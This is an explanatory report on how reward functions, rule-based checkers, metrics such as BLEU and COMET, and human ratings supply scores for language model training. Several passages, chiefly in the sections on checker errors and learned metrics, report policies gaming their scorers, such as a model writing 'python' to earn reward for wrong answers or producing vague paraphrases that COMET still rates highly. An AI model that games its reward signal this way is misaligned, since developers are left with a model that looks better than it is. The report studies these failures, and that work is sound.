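# Reward models as stand-ins for human judgement in language model training

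## What is a reward function, and why must it score any prompt and any response?

In language model training, a reward function is a rule that takes a prompt (the text someone gives the model) and a response (the text the model writes in reply) and returns a number. Training adjusts the model so that its responses earn higher numbers on average. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out and receives scores for them. Reinforcement learning from human preferences first drew attention on simulated robots and Atari games, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues recount in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), and became widely known through ChatGPT.

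An essay, a summary or a piece of advice has no built-in score, so people usually judge its quality by reading it. Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers use automatic scorers in place of human judgement. The best-known is the reward model, a neural network that learns from people's past choices to score new text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats it as a proxy for the real goal. This report uses the plainer word "stand-in" for any automatic scorer that does this job.

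### Imitating answers and learning from scores

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.18. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write this as π(y | x), the probability of response y to prompt x, and call π the policy. The policy is the language model, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training of any kind changes those probabilities.

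One way to train a language model is by imitation. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, which usually follows, people write good answers to sample prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers. Imitation is simple, and developers typically start with it. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that its training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also trains the model to reproduce every human example, including the poor ones.

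A model that learns from scores is trained on text it has written itself. Even its bad responses are useful, because training can use a low score to steer the model away from similar responses, whereas imitation only provides answers to copy. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on scores derived from human choices to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. That model had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). An imitation-trained model ten times the size was preferred to the references 43% of the time. Longer summaries accounted for some, but not most, of the advantage of score-trained models in that study.

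Chu and colleagues (2025) found a starker contrast in a visual navigation task, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 10* of a course on the subject. They trained models with compass directions and tested them with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation cut it to 1.3%. They tested only one kind of change in this task, and such a large drop was probably due to the particular set-up as well as to imitation.

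A model can learn by imitation from a finite set of written answers, but learning from scores requires a way to score whatever it writes next.

### One training step

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set out the arrangement that most later work follows. A reward function r(x, y) assigns a real number to each pair of prompt x and response y. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the average of r(x, y) over prompts from some collection and responses drawn from the policy.

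In each training step, the program takes a prompt from the collection, has the policy write several responses, and gives each one a reward. It then calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average, and adjusts the policy to make above-average responses more probable and below-average ones less probable.

Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that a prompt asks a factual question and that only three responses are possible.

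| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but vague | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B: wrong | 0.3 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.27 |
| C: correct and precise | 0.2 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.22 |

The expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 from each reward gives the advantages, and multiplying each advantage by the response's probability gives the push on that response. B receives a bigger push than C, although C's reward is further from the average, because the policy currently produces B more often. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) derives this product for a simplified policy in which each response has its own adjustable strength and a probability proportional to e raised to that strength. In a real network, a push on one response also raises or lowers the probabilities of similar responses.

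If the program adds each push in full to the corresponding strength, the probabilities become roughly 0.52, 0.23 and 0.25, and the expected reward rises from 0.9 to 1.02. Response A's reward of 1 is now slightly below average, so the next step will push it down. The same reward therefore encourages a response while the policy's expected reward is below 1 and discourages it once the policy has improved past that point.

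Real training cannot list every response, so it works from samples. For a group of G responses to one prompt, Han and Hu give the basic update as the average of

(r(x, yᵢ) − r̄) × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

over the group. Here r̄ is the group's mean reward, and the factor on the right is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make response yᵢ more probable. The probability no longer appears as a separate multiplier, because a response with probability 0.5 turns up in about half the draws and gets its extra weight that way.

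### What happens when a score is missing

Now suppose the reward for response C is unknown, and call it r. The expected reward becomes 0.5 + 0.2r. Since every advantage is measured from that average, all three are now unknown. We can't even tell whether the step should make A more or less likely, because that depends on whether r is below or above 2.5. Without r, we can't compute the update for any of the responses, including those whose rewards we know.

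There is no neutral way to leave a response unscored, because the obvious workarounds all give it a score in effect. If the program enters a zero for C, the average falls to 0.5 and C's advantage becomes −0.5, so training pushes down the best of the three responses. If the program leaves C out, the average over A and B is 0.625, and training pushes A up strongly but gives C no push, exactly as if C had earned a reward of 0.625.

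The score also has to cover the complete response. The reward usually comes only at the last token, partly because, as Chaudhari and colleagues observe, people are unlikely to give feedback on half a sentence.

### Why a table of ratings cannot do the job

Ratings can't all be collected in advance and looked up during training, because there are too many possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token response has 100,000 choices at each position, so a single prompt has (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of that length. Even the early experiments, which were far smaller, allowed too many responses to rate. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues had a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens continue a passage by 24 tokens, which allows about 10¹¹³ continuations.

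Nearly all of these strings are gibberish that no policy would ever produce, but the plausible ones are still too many for people to rate. If only two tokens were plausible at each of the 100 positions, there would still be about 10³⁰ responses to a single prompt. A million people each rating one response per second would need about 40 quadrillion years to rate them all.

Rating only the responses that the policy writes at the start of training would work for just the first step. That step changes the probabilities, and the policy begins to write responses that were too rare to appear before. Lambert notes that the standard algorithms for language models learn from recently generated samples rather than from a store of old scores, so a table of ratings would go out of date as fast as training progressed. (Some methods do train directly on stored comparisons, without a separate scorer.) Ziegler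 and colleagues used about two million sampled responses in each training run. For the tasks of writing in a given style, they had 5,000 human comparisons, in each of which a person picked the best of four continuations. They needed a way to apply the judgement in those 5,000 choices to two million new texts.

The training method requires a reward function to score any response, but the range of prompts it must cover depends on what the developer wants to train the model to do. Someone who trains a model only on arithmetic needs a scorer only for arithmetic. A general-purpose assistant has to handle nearly anything a user might type, so a developer who wants to train it on that whole range needs a scorer with the same range. In both cases the score must depend on the prompt as well as the response, since "Paris" is a good answer to one question and a bad answer to most others.

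### Existing, comparable and right

A reward function must meet several requirements that are easily confused. The least demanding is to return a number for every response the policy samples, which any computable function of the text can do. For example, a program that counts the letter "e" could score every response, but training against it would produce a model that writes a great many e's.

Scores for the same prompt must also be comparable. Suppose two annotators, the people who judge responses, each mark half of the responses to a question, and one gives two points more than the other for the same quality. The average then falls somewhere between their two scales, and training favours responses simply because the generous annotator marked them. Scores need not be as comparable across prompts. Adding 100 to all three rewards in the worked example also raises their average by 100 and leaves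 every advantage unchanged, so a scorer may be generous on poetry and harsh on law without affecting the advantages. The spread of the scores still matters, because a prompt whose rewards range over hundreds of points will produce far larger updates than one whose rewards range from 0 to 2. Some algorithms therefore divide by the spread within each group.

Finally, the scores must be accurate on the responses that the policy writes at each point in training. Mistakes about responses that the policy almost never produces do little harm. But training changes what the policy writes, so a scorer built from judgements of the original model's writing must later score kinds of text that no one judged. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this difficulty in terms of coverage. Human labels cover a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of prompt and response, and nearly all of the many functions that fit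 those labels perfectly give wrong scores elsewhere.

Ziegler and colleagues trained one summarising model with a reward model that had seen only judgements of the original model's output, and another with a reward model they kept retraining on new judgements of the current policy's output. People preferred the second model's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time. On the style tasks, which needed little data, the two approaches performed about equally well. How quickly a reward model becomes outdated seems to depend on how hard the task is to judge, though two kinds of task are limited evidence for a general claim.

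### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Because scores are most trustworthy near the starting point, Ziegler and colleagues did not maximise reward alone. They subtracted a charge for distance, and the usual objective has had this form since:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model and KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. In practice the program subtracts β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) from each response's reward, so a response that has become much more probable than it was under π₀ needs a higher score to offset the penalty.

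Chaudhari and colleagues and Lambert both give a formula for the best possible policy under this objective. It multiplies each response's original probability by e raised to the power r/β, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The table below applies the formula to responses A, B and C to show the effect of the penalty. Its last column is for the case where the scorer was wrong about C, which contains an invented detail and deserves a score of 0.

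| β | Final probabilities of A, B, C | True average reward if C deserves 2 | True average reward if C deserves 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50, 0.27, 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.43, 0.10, 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

When β is high, the policy barely changes, so the scorer's accurate and mistaken scores both have little effect. As β gets low, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring response. Choosing β is in effect a judgement about how far to trust the scorer.

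For stand-ins, the penalty's most important purpose is to keep the policy where the scores are valid. Stiennon and colleagues note that it also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, annotators judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty's pull towards the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that when β is zero, the objective makes no reference to the starting model, so the policy may lose abilities it had before.

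Even so, many developers have recently set β to zero. In a 2026 lecture, Lambert reports that the makers of the GLM-5 model removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, also omit it. When Lambert's own group trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out of the final recipe. Much of this training uses rewards that a program can check, which Lambert considers much less prone to exploitation than reward models. If he is right, developers have dropped the penalty where it is least needed, which is no reason to drop it when a reward model supplies the score.

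### Where the score can come from

The cheapest source of reward is a fixed rule. A program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known one, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that such a rule always gives the same response the same score, costs almost nothing to run, and lets the developer know exactly what the training encourages. It recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly is not checkable. Automatic metrics extend the idea to ordinary prose by comparing a response with a reference text, an example answer written by a person. Before reward models came into use, researchers trained translation systems on one such metric, BLEU, and summarisers on another, ROUGE.

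People can judge almost any response to almost any prompt, and the other sources of reward try to reproduce their judgement. But people are slow and expensive, and they most often give their opinion as a comparison ("this one is better than that one"), which has to be turned into a number before a training step can use it.

A trained reward model turns such comparisons into numbers. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains that, given two responses to the same prompt, the people who supplied the comparisons are more likely to prefer the one with the higher score. Developers usually build a reward model by adapting a large language model, because judging whether a response suits a prompt requires understanding the prompt. The resulting model returns a score for any text, even text unlike anything people judged.

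The remaining source is a language model instructed to judge responses, often with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The judge assesses the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a single right answer, but one that depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

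Developers increasingly mix these sources. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) observes that reward models apply broadly but can be opaque, while program-checked rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check. Its method combines scores from a rubric, an overall judgement and code into a single reward, so that a program checks what it can and a model judges the rest.

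## Can a fixed rule or an automatic metric supply the score?

A fixed rule can supply the score wherever a program can check whether a response is correct. Researchers call such a score a verifiable reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the training recipe for Tülu 3, an openly released language model, and credit the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. Most open models that reason at length before answering now learn from these rewards, mainly on mathematics and programming.

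### Matching answers and running tests

To score a response to a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with an answer key. Suppose the key holds 1/2 and the response ends with "so the probability is 0.5." The program has to find "0.5", drop the full stop, and match 0.5 to 1/2. Some programs compare only the characters, some allow a small numerical difference, and some use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a typical scoring rule, in which a response earns 1 if its extracted answer matches the key, and 0 if the answer is wrong or the program cannot read it.

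For code, the program runs what the model wrote on a set of tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. A sorting function, for instance, should turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. For proofs in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker confirms that every step follows.

A reward of 0 or 1 is enough for the training step described earlier. If the policy writes five responses and two are correct, the average is 0.4, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.6 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.4. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Gupta and Joshi note that such uniform groups of responses are common even when the checker makes no mistakes, and some training methods filter them out.

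### Errors in the checkers

Automatic checkers sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used answer checkers by rewriting correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection was an error. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one popular checker on its default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and even a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection. Another checker allowed a difference of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer below that. Real models do not produce these variants in equal numbers, so Xin's rates show how fragile the checkers are, not how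 often they misjudge a model in training.

For real responses, Gupta and Joshi collected results from 58 studies. On mathematics, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Software tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of programming problems, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that stricter tests rejected, although on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so if someone has translated the problem into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof may solve a different problem.

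A short calculation gives the effect of such errors on training, provided that they strike at random. Let *a* be the share of wrong responses that a checker accepts and *b* the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the gap between them is

1 − a − b

Training works from differences between rewards, so the speed of learning depends on the gap between the shares of correct and wrong responses that a checker accepts. A checker that accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 25% of correct ones has a gap of 0.7 (0.75 − 0.05), so learning should run at about 70% of its normal speed. At a gap of zero the rewards carry no information about correctness, and below zero wrong responses receive higher rewards on average than correct ones.

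Some policies withstand a lot of random error. The survey reports an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which flipping the reward on 40% of the questions left a gap of only 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

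Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous than random ones, which it cannot learn to produce. Egashira and colleagues altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that writing the word "python", which a policy can easily learn to do, could earn a reward for a wrong answer. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered checker. When Zhang trained a model against leaky software tests, however, the leaks inflated the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on separate problems hardly changed. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error.

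### Prompts that no program can check

Most requests to a general assistant have no answer key. Someone may want a letter of condolence, comments on a business plan, or help deciding whether to change jobs. A program can check that the letter is under 200 words and mentions the right name, but not that it would comfort the person who receives it. Even in mathematics, checking the final answer covers only part of the response. A student who asks for an explanation needs clear, correct steps, but a response that reaches the right answer through faulty steps still passes the check.

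One way round this would be to train only on checkable prompts and hope that the improvement carries over to the rest. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares a model trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards to one trained on chat prompts with a reward model. They solved 79.8% and 79.2% of mathematics problems respectively, and gained about equally on programming problems, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests from real users, the mathematics-trained model scored 62.8 and the chat-trained model 77.0, after a correction for length and formatting. Reasoning ability therefore carried over in both directions, but the quality of open-ended responses depended much more on the type of training. Arena-Hard is scored by a model, and preferences that this judge shares with the reward model may explain part of the gap,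 though 14 points is a large difference.

Developers can extend verifiable rewards with rubrics that combine program checks and judgement, but on open-ended prompts most of the score then comes from the judgement. An automatic metric compares the response with a reference text, so no one has to judge each response.

### BLEU and ROUGE

The best-known metric of this kind is BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 for machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, the program finds the precision pₙ, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference text. It counts each n-gram no more often than the reference contains it, since otherwise a response consisting of "the the the the" could score perfectly on single words. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025),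 in *BLEUBERI*, give the full formula:

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

The weights w are usually a quarter each, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the four precisions. Without BP, the brevity penalty, a very short response could score well by containing only a few words likely to appear in the reference. For a response of c words and a reference of r words, BP is 1 if c > r and e raised to the power 1 − r/c otherwise.

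Suppose the reference is "take the medicine with food". The table gives scores for three responses, based on matching runs of up to three words. Runs of four are left out because no response shares one with the reference, and having no matches at any one length makes the whole score zero. Practical versions of BLEU avoid this by adding small amounts to the counts.

| Response | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Brevity penalty | Score |
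|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take the medicine without food | 4/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.51 |
| take the medicine | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| eat something when you take this drug | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 1 | 0 |

The first response tells the patient the opposite of the right instruction and scores 0.51, while the third gives the right instruction in other words and scores zero. "Take the medicine alongside food" would also score 0.51, because "alongside" and "without" each count in BLEU as one word that is not in the reference.

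ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, mostly counts in the other direction, measuring the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the response, because a good summary should cover what the reference covers. If we count single words, "take the medicine without food" recovers four of the reference's five words and the paraphrase recovers one, so ROUGE also wrongly scores it above the paraphrase. Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that a reward model predicted people's choices between summaries better than ROUGE did.

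These metrics work better for ranking whole systems than for judging single sentences, since accidents of wording tend to average out over thousands of sentences. But *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) describes an analysis by Mathur and colleagues of a 2019 translation competition, which found that the correlation between human judgement and almost every automatic metric fell to zero or below when only the best few systems were compared. A metric that can separate bad translation systems from good ones may therefore be no help in ranking the good ones, and finer distinctions of this kind matter more in training as the policy improves.

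### Training a translator on word overlap

Google tried overlap as a training reward in its 2016 neural translation system. The engineers first trained the system to imitate human translations, then continued with reinforcement learning. Because BLEU behaves badly on single sentences, they used a similar metric they named GLEU. It pools all runs of one to four words, calculates the share of the response's runs that match the reference and the share of the reference's runs that match the response, and takes the smaller share. In the medicine example, "take the medicine without food" shares 7 of 14 runs with the reference and scores 0.5. The paraphrase shares 1 of its 22 runs and scores about 0.05.

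The training raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 on English to French, as intended, but BLEU fell slightly on English to German, from 24.67 to 24.60. Google then combined eight English-to-French models and asked people to rate translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6.

| English-to-French translations | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
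| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The neural system's score could have risen from 4.46 towards 4.82, but the extra training did not improve it. The engineers suggested that 500 sentences might be too few, that a gain of 0.81 BLEU might be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU might not match what people see as quality. The experiment does not show which of these explanations is right, and a drop of 0.02 is not evidence of harm. Still, the result was enough for Google to leave reinforcement learning out of its tests on production data.

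### BLEU with references from stronger models

Nine years later Chang and colleagues tried BLEU on general instructions, where it should do worse than in translation because there are many more good responses. They took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' responses and pick the better one. They had several language models write reference answers, then checked how often BLEU gave the higher score to the response the user had chosen.

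| Scorer | Agreement with users' choices |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

BLEU comes surprisingly close to the reward models. The length rule provides a baseline for all these figures, since a scorer that considered only length would be right about two times in three.

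BLEU does better on long responses than the medicine example suggests, because they share many kinds of detail with a good reference. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference gave 6.1 billion under a heading for each language. A response with the same figure and similar headings scored 0.18, while one with wrong figures scored 0.10, so the overlap reflected both the fact and the format. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look quite different.

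BLEU's agreement with users also depended on which model wrote the reference. Agreement was above 72% with one reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but fell to 60.9% with one from a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, which is worse than choosing the longer response. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a strong model, but its references gave only 69.5% agreement, apparently because they were about four and a half times as long as the responses they were compared with.

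Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a training reward. They took 50,000 prompts, kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's responses had the lowest BLEU scores, and trained three models. The table gives averages over four instruction benchmarks scored by a model judge. The imitation runs used the same reference answers and as many training steps as the reinforcement learning runs.

| Model | Start | BLEU as reward | Reward model | Imitation |
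|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |

Random rewards raised the larger Qwen model only to 35.3, so BLEU was supplying real information. The model trained on BLEU also did better than the one trained on the reward model in two of three tests of factual accuracy, and tied in the third. Two people compared 120 pairs of responses from the larger Qwen models without knowing which model wrote each response. One judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Both were co-authors, though they had not set up the task. Because these figures count ties in BLEU's favour, the second annotator preferred the response from reward model training outright in 47.5% of cases. That is consistent with the two models being roughly equal, but the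 BLEU-trained model could also be slightly worse.

The quality signal comes from the references. In a smaller experiment on 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model reached 45.3 with references from the original dataset, nearly half of which people had written. With the same formula, it reached 42.4 with Claude's references and only 34.6 with Gemini's, which is almost where it started. Plain imitation of the same references also matched or beat BLEU on two of the three models, and was level with it on the third. BLEU seems to transfer quality from the reference to the policy, much as imitation does, and to provide little independent measure of quality. If the policy writes something better than the reference, BLEU will usually give it a lower score for being different.

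This may also explain why Google gained so little. Google had already trained its system to imitate millions of human translations, so rewarding it for resembling human translations could add little. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, started with Qwen models that had not undergone supervised fine-tuning, though their pre-training data probably included some instructions and answers. They credit their success to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say which factor mattered most.

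BLEU remains attractive because it is fast and inexpensive. A fast implementation scores a response in under a thousandth of a second, about fifty times faster than the smaller reward model. BLEU needs reference answers, but generating them with Claude for all 50,000 prompts cost only $237.

### Metrics trained on human ratings

A metric needs to capture some meaning to recognise that "eat something when you take this drug" means the same as the reference. BLEURT does this with a neural network already trained on a large body of text. Shu and colleagues describe how its developers trained the network further, first to predict several automatic measures, including BLEU, on artificially altered sentences, and then to predict scores that people had given to translations in the yearly competitions of 2017 to 2019. BLEURT takes a reference and a response and returns a number. COMET works similarly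 but also takes the sentence in the original language, and a version called CometKiwi needs no reference.

Removing the reference can improve a metric, because references are often poor. For *SEAHORSE* (2023), researchers at Google asked trained annotators six yes-or-no questions about each of 96,645 summaries in six languages. The annotators judged that the article supported everything in the summary for only 54% of the human-written references, compared with 69% of the summaries from a large language model trained on the task. News writers may never have meant those references to stand in for the article, but a metric that rewards overlap with them would still teach a model to include details the article lacks. The researchers instead trained a network to predict the annotator's answer from the article and summary, with a separate metric for each of the six questions.

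Shu and colleagues tested whether BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, makes a better reward than BLEU. Ordinary translation models for four language pairs each generated ten candidate translations per sentence. BLEURT scored the candidates, and training made the best one more probable and the worst less probable. The table compares the models before and after this training.

| Translation into English from | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
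|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.21 | 28.94 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.81 | 20.75 |

The Japanese translations had become far worse by BLEU, but people who compared them with human reference translations disagreed. For German, Russian and Japanese, annotators judged 50 translations each on accuracy of meaning, fluency and coverage (how much of the source's information a translation keeps). Coverage was the only criterion on which the models trained on BLEURT beat the starting models in every language. Across the three languages, they won 23% of the coverage comparisons, lost 17% and tied the rest.

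That is a difference of about nine translations out of 150, so the evidence for a gain is weak. Models trained on a form of BLEU also beat the starting models on accuracy of meaning by 26% to 16%, while those trained on BLEURT won by only 24% to 22%. When the two were compared directly, the BLEURT models did slightly better. There are too few votes to tell which reward is better, but they do show that a fall of eight BLEU points need not mean worse translations. Shu and colleagues also noticed that swapping one surname for another could change a BLEURT score a great deal, a weakness that harder training could exploit.

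Drops in BLEU are also hard to interpret in more recent work. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) trains a translation model on COMET and model judges, and reports lower BLEU than for models trained by imitation. It suggests that imitation pulls a model towards the reference's exact words, while people sometimes prefer a freer translation. That is plausible, but BLEU also falls when training goes wrong. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a model trained only on COMET or CometKiwi lost BLEU quickly because it started writing vague paraphrases or copying source words untranslated. COMET still scored these outputs highly. Adding BLEU to the reward stopped the problem, and both measures then rose. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects similar failures in another learned metric, MetricX, and finds that models exploit them during training.

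BLEU is a cruder metric than COMET, yet it could repair a reward based on COMET. COMET can give high scores to many different wordings, so a policy can drift towards phrasing that only sounds right. BLEU limits that drift because it scores how closely the wording matches a reference translation, though it would be a poor measure of quality by itself. The two metrics have different weaknesses, so a response that exploits one is less likely to score well on the other. People still have to read the translations to tell whether a given fall in BLEU is harmless or a sign of a problem.

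### Small metrics against large language models

A metric trained on human ratings for one task can judge that task well even if it is much smaller than a general language model. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward model researchers have largely ignored this, and supports the argument with two experiments.

In one test for reward models, the scorer has to pick which of two translations people rated higher. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on the difficult pairs, where the human ratings were close. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for CometKiwi and for the two strongest language models in the test.

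| Translation direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86 | 80 | 79 |
| English to German | 68 | 61 | 69 |
| German to English | 59 | 71 | 62 |
| Chinese to English | 59 | 77 | 76 |

CometKiwi beats both larger models only on English to Chinese translation. It roughly ties with the better of them on English to German and loses clearly on translation into English. This is still impressive for its size, particularly since the test's creators had not tried any translation metric and had concluded that difficult translations might need more sophisticated methods. But the results do not show that metrics generally judge translation better than language models do.

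The other experiment used the *SEAHORSE* question about whether an article supports everything in its summary. Gehrmann gave several language models the annotators' instructions and compared the models' answers with the annotators' on 7,793 summaries. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.50 with the annotators', compared with 0.59 for the metric that *SEAHORSE* had trained for this question.

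That metric had an advantage because it was trained on tens of thousands of answers from the same pool of annotators. It may have learned their habits as well as the meaning of the question. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, while two human annotators agreed only 73% of the time, so the language models may have been consistently applying a different standard from the annotators'. If so, the metric did better partly because it had learned to predict these particular people. Gehrmann allows that quirks in the annotations could explain the result. The language models also date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones might do better.

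### What ties a metric to its task

A metric such as BLEU can score a response only if the prompt already has a reference. Chang and colleagues had language models write the references, which they could in principle do for any prompt. But the policy then depends on a stronger model, or people, having already answered the prompt well, and a laboratory training the strongest model available has no stronger model to write its references. Even with a good reference, overlap is a weaker measure of quality when good responses share little wording.

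CometKiwi does not need a reference, but it is still limited to translation because it was trained on people's ratings of translations. It learned which features of a sentence and its translation go with high scores. Given a request for a poem and a model's poem in response, it would still return a number, but nothing in its training would make that number a measure of the poem's quality. Even within one task, a learned metric covers only what the annotators were asked to rate. The *SEAHORSE* metric for factual support does not measure whether a summary reads well, so the researchers trained separate metrics for grammar, repetition and other qualities.

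Gehrmann points out that a reward model for a general assistant has to score a much wider range of tasks than a learned translation metric does, and must also reflect decisions such as which requests the assistant should refuse. The networks need not differ much, since both read text and return a score, and developers build both from pretrained language models. The translation metric is specific to translation because it is trained only on human judgements of translations. To score responses to users' other requests, developers need human judgements of those responses too.

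## Could people score the responses themselves, and how far do they agree?

People could in principle score every response themselves, but they would be far too slow for most training runs, so developers train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements. What the model learns depends on which question the developers asked, whom they asked, and how far those people agreed.

### Ratings, comparisons and criteria

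The most direct method is to ask people to give each response a number. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators rate summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and wrote descriptions of what a 1, a 4 and a 7 should mean. Ratings can show that two responses are both bad, or that one is accurate but incomplete.

People use scales differently, however. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) studied 7,200 translated sentences, each rated by several people. The raters largely agreed about very good and very bad translations, but a translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get individual ratings from 20 to 80. Ziegler and colleagues also found in early experiments that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores. In their tests on artificial tasks, comparisons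 were almost as useful as scores, so they asked people for comparisons instead.

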